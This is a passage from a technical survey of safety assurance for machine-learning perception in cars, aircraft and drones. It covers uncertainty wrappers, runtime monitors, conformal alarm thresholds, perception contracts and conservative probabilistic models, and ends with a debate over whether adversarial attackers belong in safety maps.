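*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) applies a wrapper to a traffic-sign classifier that classified 91.7% of its test pictures correctly. The wrapper's tree could be up to eight cuts deep, and each leaf had to contain at least 200 calibration samples, with bounds at 99.9% confidence. By the formula above, a leaf of the minimum size could not have a bound below 3.4%, even with no errors. A tree with more leaves describes the conditions more precisely, but each bound is then based on fewer pictures. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing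 cells.

The confidence level applies to each leaf separately, as it does to each of RF-ProVe's boxes. A tree eight cuts deep can have 256 leaves, so if the leaves are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach about 23%.

The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent. Two hundred consecutive frames of one traffic sign provide little more information than a single frame, so counting them separately would make the bound far too low. The bound also changes abruptly between leaves. With a cut at 4 km, pictures taken at visibilities of 3.99 km and 4.01 km get different bounds although they look the same.

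### Conditions nobody recorded

If the runway recordings contain no snow, an attribute search can't report a snow group and Domino has no snowy pictures to cluster. The only valid upper bound on the failure rate in snow is then 100%. But if snow isn't among the factors in a wrapper's tree, an approach to a snow-covered runway in clear air falls into the clear-air leaf and receives that leaf's low bound. Wrappers therefore include a separate check on whether an input lies within the intended scope, which the next section covers.

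Engineers can look for some of these gaps before the system goes into use. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses k-projection coverage, which checks whether combinations of values for k attributes occur in the test set. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values, so covering every pair is realistic. Some missing combinations, such as the paper's example of sun, snow and a rainbow together, are hardly worth pursuing.

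Sahu and Carlan used this measure, along with others, to extend the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, and measured performance fell in both cases. Part of the drop arises because their process favours new pictures on which the network does badly. The drop still shows that the original test sets lacked conditions in which the networks were weak.

Coverage measures only the attributes on the list. If nobody listed standing water on the runway, a test set with no wet runways could still reach 100% coverage.

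## Recognising at run time which region an input is in

The map of the runway detector gives a miss rate of 0.1% in clear air and 9.1% in poor visibility. To use the map during an approach, the aircraft's computer has to determine which region the current input is in. Suppose it classifies one in ten poor-visibility approaches as clear. At the first airport, where 10% of approaches are in poor visibility, the miss rate on approaches classified as clear doubles to 0.2%. At the foggier airport, where the share is 50%, it rises ninefold to 0.9%.

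A monitor checks, during operation, whether the network's current output can be trusted. It can easily tell whether an input is in a region defined by pixels or activations, because the computer has both. A region defined by fog or distance is harder, because the camera doesn't measure visibility in kilometres, and estimating it from a picture is another perception task. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that a description of the operational design domain may refer to events the finished system can't observe. A simulator records such events, so engineers can use simulated runs to train a monitor to infer them from signals it will have in operation.

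*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey, sorts monitors by where they get their information. An internal monitor is part of the network, which learns to report its own uncertainty or to decline to answer. An external monitor is a separate component that reads the network's inputs, activations or outputs, or data from other sensors. Engineers can add an external monitor to a finished network without retraining it.

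Many monitors flag unfamiliar inputs, but a network can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should score monitors by how well they catch the network's actual errors.

### How monitors decide

The most direct method is to measure the conditions with other sensors and compare them with the region's limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a runway detector and synthetic pictures from Google Earth. The monitor accepts a picture only if the aircraft's position and attitude lie within fixed ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 10° of roll. Satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply these values in flight. The pictures have no weather records, so this monitor can't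 distinguish fog from clear air.

An input can also meet every listed condition and still be unfamiliar to the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training pictures. Other monitors therefore measure how far an input is from the training data. *Towards safe machine learning for CPS infer uncertainty from training data* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) uses a tree to divide the input space into regions with many or few training examples, so the system can reject inputs from the sparse regions.

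*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that compares a traffic-sign picture with the training pictures in each of the three colour channels. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one set of values into the other. The p-value is the share of random resamples that lie at least as far from the training data as the new picture does. Under the paper's formula, the monitor flags a picture if the p-value is 0.01 or less in any channel. Because any of the three channels can trigger a flag, the monitor could wrongly flag up to 3% of ordinary pictures, compared with up to 1% for a single channel.

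Dario and colleagues use a simpler test based on brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. Their monitor rejects a picture if any of these values is extreme compared with the training pictures, for example in the outermost 1%.

The National Academies note that deep networks learn to represent only the features their training task requires. A distance measured on those features can therefore miss a new kind of object, as activation rules can.

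The activation rules and polyhedra from earlier sections can also serve as monitors. Dario and colleagues use boxes instead. They record the activations in the last layer before the output for correct detections on the training pictures, sort these activations into clusters, and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor rejects a detection whose activations lie outside every box. For example, suppose correct detections produce pairs of activations near (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). A single box around both groups would also accept (0.5, 0.5), while two small boxes would reject it.

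A failure predictor learns from the network's past mistakes. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built one for a detector that finds road users with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They count a frame as an error if the detector misses at least one road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. For each channel of the layers they monitor, they record five statistics, such as the mean and maximum activation. A small network uses these statistics from the last four frames to estimate the probability of an error.

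They also tested the detector's own confidence as a warning signal, and it did worse than chance. Frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so their top confidence score is often high even when the detector has missed something.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these monitors produce a score, and an engineer has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction uses recorded cases to set a threshold that limits the miss rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to recorded failures.

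Suppose an engineer has N recorded failures, each with a score that is low when the input looks like a failure. A new failure has the score s. The method assumes that the old and new failures are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it is no higher than the k-th smallest recorded score, s₍ₖ₎, is therefore

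P(s ≤ s₍ₖ₎) = k/(N + 1).

To keep the share of missed failures to at most ε, the engineer sets k to (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and raises an alarm whenever the score is at most s₍ₖ₎. With 30 recorded failures and ε = 10%, k is 28, and the monitor catches a new failure with probability 28/31, or about 90.3%. Because k can't exceed N, ε can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1). A miss rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 recorded failures, which may be hard to collect for a system that seldom fails.

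The guarantee holds for any score, because the derivation uses only the ranking. A poor score leads to more false alarms rather than more misses. Feldman and colleagues use the distance to the nearest recorded failure as the score, and set the threshold from each recorded failure's distance to its nearest neighbour among the others. They prove that the guarantee still holds even though they use the same failures for the score and the threshold. The alarm region is then a set of balls of equal radius around the recorded failures. Subtracting the distance to the nearest safe example from the score reduced false alarms.

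One test used a simulated drone that steers through a gate by camera. A person watched 200 flights and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Monitors built from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones kept their average rate of missed warnings below the chosen limit with each of the four methods used to compress the camera images.

The limit applies to failures as a whole. If 90% of the runway detector's failures happen in fog and 10% in glare, a monitor with a 10% miss rate could miss every failure in glare. The limit is also an average over possible sets of recorded failures, so a monitor based on one particular set may miss more than the limit.

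Exchangeability is a strong assumption too. Feldman and colleagues take only one failure from each flight, because consecutive frames are not independent. Conditions may also change after the recording. Let d be the total variation distance between old and new failures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The monitor then catches at least a share

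1 − ε − (2d − d²) × N/(N + 1)

of new failures. With N = 30, ε = 10% and d = 0.1, the guaranteed share falls from 90% to about 72%. In a simulation with two kinds of collision, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target when the recordings contained both kinds, even in the wrong proportions. When one kind was absent from the recordings, the miss rate rose sharply as that kind became more common.

An engineer can instead set the threshold from successful runs, to limit false alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports results for robots controlled by a neural network. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2% across groups of tasks. With a monitor that kept updating its threshold, but only after successful runs, the rate was between 8.2% and 8.9%, though it reached 19% to 37% when several conditions changed together. When the researchers also let the monitor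 update after failures, the share of failing runs it flagged on one group of tasks fell from 94.1% to 29.4%, presumably because it came to treat failures as normal.

### Why most alarms can be false

Ferreira and colleagues list recall (here the share of bad inputs that the monitor rejects), precision (the share of rejected inputs that were bad) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good inputs that the monitor rejects). Another common score, AUROC, is the probability that the monitor rates a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues' predictor has an AUROC of 0.704.

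Precision depends heavily on how common bad inputs are. Suppose 1% of frames are unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 frames:

| | Unsafe frames | Safe frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 alarms, 495 (84%) are false. The monitor misses five unsafe frames, or 1 in every 2,000 frames overall. It is useful because only 0.05% of the frames it accepts are unsafe, compared with 1% of all frames. But at 30 frames per second it gives about three false alarms every two seconds, so a car couldn't brake at each one. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 1% for at least half the alarms to be genuine.

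Even if a monitor raises no false alarms in testing, most of its alarms in use may be false. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the system had not detected, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 3.6% and 1% of scenarios contain such a failure, about 79% of alarms would be false.

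### Rejecting more inputs to make fewer errors

Lowering the alarm threshold makes a monitor catch more errors but also reject more good inputs. Yatbaz and colleagues measured this trade-off on 6,019 frames, 15.25% of which contained an error. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Errors caught | Good frames rejected | Frames accepted | Error rate among accepted frames |
|---|---|---|---|
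| No monitor | 0% | 100% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 23.9% | 72% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 21% | 3.6% |

The system has to reject almost four frames in five to cut the error rate to about a quarter. A monitor based on distance from error-free training frames did worse, rejecting 87.4% of good frames at 95% recall. These thresholds come from the test frames, so a threshold fixed in advance might give a different recall.

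A monitor that rejects inputs at random also rejects some that cause errors, but it leaves the error rate among accepted inputs unchanged, so that rate is worth calculating. Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 pictures, and the runway detector made an error on 20.2% of them. (The recall they report for the detector implies an error rate of at least 21.9%, since every picture shows one runway.) The percentages below are calculated from their results.

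| Monitor | Errors caught | Good pictures rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and boxes | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch about half the errors, a result Dario and colleagues emphasise, but they also reject 41% of all pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. With the image-statistics monitor added, the system rejected more pictures than with the other two alone, but the network was no more reliable on the pictures it accepted.

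Image statistics were more useful when Dario and colleagues damaged the pictures, but the statistics changed with the damage whether or not it affected the detector. Under mild random noise, the monitor caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of the pictures, although the detector was right on 68% of them. Under medium "frosted" blur, it caught only 16% of the errors.

In the heaviest artificial fog, the detector was right on 71% of pictures. The image-statistics monitor rejected 94% of the pictures the detector got right, and the score counts each of these rejections as a false alarm. But a 29% error rate makes this region unsafe, and an operator would switch the detector off there. A monitor meant to recognise unsafe regions therefore needs a different score from one meant to find individual errors. The position monitor also needs a different score, because it rejects some pictures for lying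 outside the conditions the detector was designed for.

### What the system does after a rejection

Many studies of monitors stop at the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues describe three main responses:

- **Switch to a fallback.** A simpler controller that doesn't need the network can take over, but such a controller is hard to build when the task depends on vision. The usual alternatives are a human driver, who may react too slowly, and emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a motorway.
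- **Get a better answer.** The system can remove haze from the picture, use a backup sensor, or give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't tell a car from a truck.
- **Record the case.** Engineers can label the rejected input and use it for retraining, which helps later versions but not the current trip.

The response can also depend on how serious the problem is. Arshadizadeh and colleagues define six levels for a vehicle following others in a convoy, from normal driving through caution and slowing down to hard braking. The last level applies when the monitor rejects the sign recogniser's input, and the vehicle falls back to a limited form of adaptive cruise control. The National Academies recommend actions that also reduce the uncertainty. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer to give its vision system a better view.

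For the runway detector, handing over to the pilot works when glare makes the network unreliable but the pilot can still see the runway. In fog the pilot may not see it either, so the aircraft has to break off the approach or use other landing aids. A monitor that rejects many approaches therefore needs a fallback that is safe to use often.

The response to an alarm can also invalidate the monitor's threshold. In one of Feldman and colleagues' simulations, a drone's original controller collided with obstacles on 52% of flights. Forbidding the controller to enter the alarm region reduced this only to 32%, because the drone began to hit the corners of obstacles, where few of the recorded collisions had occurred. The new failures were therefore not exchangeable with the recorded ones. The collision rate fell to 14% when the original controller instead kept flying until its planned path entered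 the alarm region, and a backup then steered towards a recorded safe flight.

### When the detector is itself a learned component

The National Academies object to relying on such monitors. A car designed for motorways in daytime and good weather needs a detector that recognises when these conditions no longer hold. The detector might use satellite navigation for position and computer vision for light, fog and rain. If the vision component is learned, it will make errors of its own, and the car may continue driving in conditions it can't handle.

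*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) proposes a detector of this kind that would use models that process both images and text to identify driving conditions from camera images. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes learned detectors from its method because each would need its own training, safety evidence and operating domain. Something would then have to check whether the detector was inside that domain.

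One option is to give the monitor sensors that are independent of the network's. Suppose that on foggy approaches, a monitor fails to recognise the fog 5% of the time and the runway detector misses the runway 9.1% of the time. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.46% of foggy approaches. If they share a camera and the monitor fails only when the detector does, both fail on 5%, about 11 times as many. A separate visibility sensor makes such joint failures less likely, but it measures only visibility.

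Another reply is to keep the checks simple, because engineers can verify a rule such as "reject if the roll exceeds 10°" far more easily than a neural network. This approach has limits, however. Dario and colleagues' position and image-statistics checks barely lowered the error rate on ordinary pictures. The scope check that accompanies an uncertainty wrapper has similar limits if it covers only listed conditions.

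Engineers can also set cautious thresholds. Suppose a visibility sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 km. With a limit of 4 km, the system would wrongly accept half of the approaches on which the true visibility is just below 4 km. Raising the limit to 5 km cuts this to about 2.3%, but the system then rejects most approaches with visibility between 4 and 5 km, on which the detector works well. A cautious threshold helps only if the problem affects the score, and an attacker can design inputs for which it doesn't, as a later section discusses.

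The National Academies suggest having independent teams collect the data for testing the detector, because one team may overlook the same conditions in both training and testing. They acknowledge that nobody can confirm before deployment that the test data represent every way of leaving the operating domain.

A learned monitor can still be useful if it can only reject outputs and the fallback is safe. It then catches some errors that would otherwise get through, and its mistakes reduce availability rather than safety. The objection matters most when a safety argument relies on the monitor to catch nearly every error. Yatbaz and colleagues don't claim that their monitor does this, and recommend using it as one of several warning signals.

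## Which perception errors endanger the whole system

A monitor that flags every likely error also flags harmless ones. If an automatic braking system uses radar for everything within 30 m, its camera can miss a car 5 m ahead without affecting the brakes. The whole system's unsafe region, where the vehicle acts dangerously, can therefore be much smaller than the region where the network errs.

Perception errors that are harmless one at a time can together endanger the system. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m away and must stop at least 5 m short of it. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 m, which leaves a margin of 20 m. If the camera takes ten pictures per second, each one in which the detector misses the obstacle uses up 2 m of that margin. The car can still stop in time after ten consecutive misses, but not after eleven.

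If the detector misses 10% of pictures and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of the first eleven is 1 in 100 billion. If it instead never recognises one kind of obstacle, and that kind makes up 10% of obstacles on the road, it still misses 10% of pictures, but 10% of encounters end badly. Small measurement errors can also add up. A car that misjudges its heading by 0.5° at 20 m/s drifts sideways by 17 cm per second, and will leave its lane within seconds if nothing corrects the drift.

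Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, recommend analysing the whole system before the network, because an analysis of the network alone can overlook risks that arise from its interaction with other components. The taxiing and braking maps from an earlier section already show whether the vehicle's path is safe, but producing them requires a verifier that can handle the perception network. The methods below mostly treat the network as a black box.

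### Perception that is always right or always wrong

Falsification is the search for a case in which a system breaks a requirement. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduce the search by first working out where the network's errors could matter:

1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and simulate the system over a range of starting conditions. Any failure is then the fault of the other components.
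2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and simulate the same conditions again.
3. Keep the conditions in which the system is safe with perfect perception but unsafe with perception that is always wrong. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for pictures from this region that the real network misreads.
5. Simulate the whole system with the real network on those pictures, to see which errors cause a failure.

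In the main example, a simulated car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 m away. Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the brake controller depends on an image classifier to detect a car ahead. A program can easily search all combinations of speed and distance, but not all possible pictures, because each picture has 1.8 million colour values. The controller ignores the classifier below 30 m, so the region of uncertainty contains only greater distances.

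Dreossi and colleagues looked for misread pictures by drawing a car on a desert road and varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness. They ran the classifier AlexNet on 1,000 combinations and fitted a simple function to predict where AlexNet fails. The function disagreed with AlexNet 8.7% of the time on 300 new pictures. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, so they simulated the braking system with dim pictures of such cars. The table gives the smallest distance between the vehicles in six simulations with misread pictures. A negative value means a collision.

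| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 m |

AlexNet's errors therefore mattered in only three of these cases. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the vehicle in the 27 mph case to the side of the road, AlexNet recognised it and the car stopped with 9.1 m to spare. Another classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a picture of a car 4.88 m away, but this had no effect because the controller doesn't use the classifier at that distance.

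The table has no simple border between harmless and dangerous errors. The car collided from 40 m at 25 mph, but not from 35 m at 24 mph, so an engineer can't infer one result from nearby ones. A real car can stop from 25 mph in about 8 m, well within the radar's range, so the collisions probably depend on how the simulated controller reacts to a missing warning. Another controller would have a different region of uncertainty.

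Perception that is wrong only some of the time can be more dangerous than perception that is always wrong. Suppose a car is about to overtake and its network always reports a free lane as occupied and an occupied lane as free. This steady error might keep the car in its lane, while a report that changes back and forth could make it pull out and then hesitate. The method would drop such a condition in the third step. Dreossi and colleagues point out that one can instead skip the always-wrong analysis and examine every condition that is safe with perfect perception, which avoids this problem but leaves more pictures to search.

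In a second example, Dreossi and colleagues skipped both analyses and tested a network that detects cows on the road. The network was right on 95% of its validation pictures, but most simulations with pictures it misread ended in a collision. Neither example shows how many failures remain. They suggest that dividing the input space in the same way could support a proof if someone could cover the region of uncertainty systematically.

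### Proven regions as assumptions

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, aim for such a proof with assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves that the brakes and the vehicle meet a requirement P as long as the network meets an assumption A, and then proves that the network meets A. The two proofs establish P for the whole system, so no program has to analyse the network and the vehicle at once.

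In their example, the car must come to a stop within three seconds whenever a traffic light is red. The proof relies on two contracts:

- **Brakes and vehicle:** if the network reports "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds.
- **Network:** every picture within distance r of a centre c gets the same label as c.

The regions in the network's contract come from DeepSafe, the clustering method described earlier. If c is a picture of a red light, the combined proof covers every picture in its region. For ACAS Xu, Păsăreanu and colleagues report 177 regions, of which 125 are safe against every wrong advisory and 52 only against particular ones. One region has an L1 radius of 0.28 in normalised inputs, so it fills about 0.05% of the input space if each of the five inputs has a range of 1.

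The proof doesn't cover pictures outside all the regions, so the system needs a monitor that detects them and triggers a safe response. The proof also depends on DeepSafe's hypothesis that every picture in a red-light region shows a red light. The network's contract is stricter than the requirement, because even one error inside a region violates the contract. A car that misreads one picture and reads the next correctly could still stop within three seconds.

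### Perception contracts

Many perception models estimate quantities such as position, and small errors may be acceptable. A perception contract limits these errors according to the vehicle's state, such as its position, heading and speed. An aircraft 2 km from the runway can misjudge its sideways position by 10 m and correct this later, but the same error at touchdown could put it off the runway.

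Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois applied such contracts to lane keeping in 2022. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, from the same group, extended them to aircraft. Let h(x, e) be the network's estimate when the true state is x and the environment, such as the lighting, is e. A contract M gives each state a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and must meet two conditions:

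- **Conformance:** h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every relevant state x and every environment e in a set E.
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement for every possible choice of estimates from M(x).

A wide contract makes conformance easy but correctness hard, because the controller has to cope with larger errors. If no contract meets both conditions, the engineer can remove environments from E. Li and colleagues automate this as follows:

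1. Sample states and environments, and run the network on each. Fit a function that predicts the typical estimate for each state, and another that gives a radius around it large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Compute all the states the vehicle could reach if every estimate stayed within the contract.
3. If these states all meet the requirement, stop and return the contract and E. If at some moment they all break it, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
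4. Otherwise, split the starting states in two, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and return to the first step.

Li and colleagues prove that the program always finishes if two conditions hold. The contracts must get closer to the network's actual behaviour as E shrinks around one nominal environment, and the system must not be on the very edge of meeting its requirement. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining set of environments will be large enough to be useful.

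They use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples. If a share p̂ of n samples lies within the contract, then the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − δ. For a margin of one percentage point and a confidence of 99.9%, n is about 34,500. As with RF-ProVe's boxes, this requires a fresh sample, but the program reuses the one to which it fitted the contract.

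### Safe and unsafe lighting for a landing aircraft

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2,300 m from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in each picture, and a geometric calculation then gives the aircraft's position and attitude. The aircraft must stay within a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The environment has two parameters: the brightness of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2, nominally 1.0) and the angle of the sun relative to the runway (from about −6° to 34°).

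After 12 rounds, the program found a set of environments in which the aircraft stays in the corridor if the network satisfies the contract. The following examples are approximate, because the program removes small cells and the border is irregular.

| Ambient light | Sun angle | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 or above 1.15 | Various | Many cells excluded | The network performs badly |
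| 0.95 to 1.1 | 14° to 23° | Excluded | Glare hides the points on the runway |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 14° to 23° | Kept | The sun makes up for the dim light |

At the same sun angles, the aircraft can land in dim light but not in nearly normal light.

The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulated landings within the set. It left the corridor in eight of the 10 landings outside the set, so the set excludes some environments in which the aircraft can land safely. By the clean-sample bound, the 30 successes alone show with 95% confidence only that at most 9.5% of landings within the set would fail.

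The proof applies only to landings in which every estimate lies within the contract, so it adds less to this evidence than it seems to. Li and colleagues aimed for only 90% of estimates to meet this condition. In the 30 test landings 98.6% did, but with about 1,000 estimates per landing, that still leaves an average of 14 outside the contract. Unless these were concentrated in a few landings, the proof covers hardly any of the landings. On one landing the aircraft left the computed set of reachable states, although it stayed in the corridor. The system evidently tolerates some violations of the contract, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

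The gap is wider in their second case, a drone flying through a series of gates. The perception system was so sensitive to fog and darkness that they lowered the target to 70%. The drone met its requirement in all 20 simulations within the final set of environments and failed in 19 of 20 outside it.

One way to avoid sampling is to calculate which images are possible. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds every pixel for a given range of object movements in the scene, then carries these bounds through the controller and the vehicle's motion. This covers geometric changes but not changes such as glare.

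### Acting on the riskiest possible state

During a drive, the computer knows the network's estimate but not the true state, so it can't check directly whether the estimate is within the contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse the contract. For an estimate y, they use

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)},

the set of all states that could have produced this estimate. The system picks the riskiest state in the set and acts as if it were the true one. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 15 to 25 m away, the controller brakes for 15 m.

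They tested this in CARLA with two published networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it left its lane or collided in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe, and scenarios took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

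Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to states that the reversed contract had left out. They had trained it on 5,000 pairs of states and estimates from three hours of driving, and on test data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The failures were unevenly spread over the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Still unsafe with correction |
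|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 0 |

All three used the same perception networks and the same reversed contract, so the danger from a perception error also depends on the controller.

The proof behind the correction also assumes that any action safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough to stop within 15 m will also stop within 25 m. It is doubtful for steering, because a car at the left edge of its lane and one at the right edge are equally at risk but need opposite corrections. If the set contains both positions, neither correction is safe for both.

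### Models that err on the side of failure

A contract treats every permitted estimate as equally possible, so it can't express that a detector usually sees an obstacle but sometimes misses it. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the network with a model that gives a range for the probability of detection at each distance:

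1. Divide the distances into bins and sort the recorded pictures into them.
2. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. With m bins, the Bonferroni correction sets each interval's confidence to 1 − α/m, for an overall confidence of 1 − α.
3. Fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function, to the detection rate over all distances. Widen each interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin.

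The third step is needed because the confidence interval covers only the average rate in the bin. Suppose there are ten bins, the overall confidence is 95%, and a detector finds the obstacle in 112 of 200 pictures (56%) taken 30 to 35 m away. The confidence interval runs from about 46% to 66%. If the curve falls from 62% to 50% across the bin, the third step widens the interval by 12 percentage points on each side, giving a final range of 34% to 78%. Narrower bins need less widening, but they contain fewer pictures, so their confidence intervals are wider.

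A program called a probabilistic model checker then combines these ranges with a model of the car and its brakes. It calculates the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision that detection rates within the ranges allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these limits with confidence 1 − α if the widening is at least as large as the real change in each bin.

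The test of the method used the CARLA simulator, with YOLO11 as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, 181,000 pictures were recorded in 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s. The braking system was then run 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs (66%). The system doesn't brake when the detector misses the obstacle, so misses early in a run can leave too little room to stop.

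For every bin width tested, the calculated range contained the whole 95% confidence interval for the true probability, but wide bins gave very cautious, imprecise ranges. Without the third step, the ranges were correct only for small bins. An earlier method that used only the observed detection rates gave ranges that never contained the true value.

The successful predictions at 20 m/s are encouraging because the data came from a much slower car. But the test covered only one obstacle in one simulator, and the condition about widening may not hold elsewhere. Cleaveland and colleagues also tried using the logistic curve's confidence intervals as the model, and these failed for small bins. This means the curve didn't match the detector exactly, but the method still relies on it to estimate changes within a bin. The detection rate could drop suddenly, for example where a shadow crosses the road,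 by more than the widening covers.

### What the methods assume about data

| Method | Main assumption about the data | Example of how it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional falsification | Generated pictures resemble what the camera would record | AlexNet may misread a drawn car but recognise a real one |
| Assume-guarantee reasoning | Inputs near the labelled examples have the same true label | A region around green lights contains a faint red one |
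| Perception contracts | Sampled estimates include nearly all those that occur in use | Snow was not among the sampled environments |
| Conservative models | Pictures are independent, and detection changes smoothly with distance | One run supplies hundreds of similar pictures |

The 181,000 CARLA pictures come from 500 runs, with about 360 pictures per run taken at roughly ten per second, so they are far from independent and the confidence intervals are too narrow. The model also assumes that the probability of detection depends only on distance. If the detector never recognises a certain vehicle, its misses come in long streaks, and the model can greatly underestimate the chance of a crash, as in the example of eleven consecutive misses.

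As with learned image decoders, unrealistic images do less harm in a search for failures than in a proof, because engineers can check each failure. If the data used to build a contract or a conservative model omits a dangerous condition, the result is a false claim of safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

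*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design that needs no model of perception errors. The main system must support each action with sensor readings, such as lidar points showing that the road ahead is clear, and a small verified monitor checks this evidence. Safety then depends on the sensors but not on the perception network.

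## What an attacker can do inside a region called safe

The error rates on a map apply to inputs that weren't selected to make the network fail. If a network fails on one input in 200, an attacker may be able to find such inputs and make the network fail every time. Researchers disagree about whether a map should account for attackers.

### The case for leaving attackers out

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most work on small changes to pictures does not address a real security problem. They looked for a product whose attackers would need changes that people can't detect, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction, for instance, could knock over the stop sign instead of designing a subtle pattern that makes the network misread it. Knocking the sign over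 takes no expertise and works against every network. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones even without an attacker.

The record of real attacks partly supports this view. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, some of which academics carried out without malice and others of which would not have served an attacker's goals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites a finding that no concrete evidence shows a real intruder ever using a model's gradient to escape detection. But network intruders rarely have access to the model, whereas an attacker can buy a car and test its cameras for months, so the record from network security is weak evidence about attacks on perception systems.

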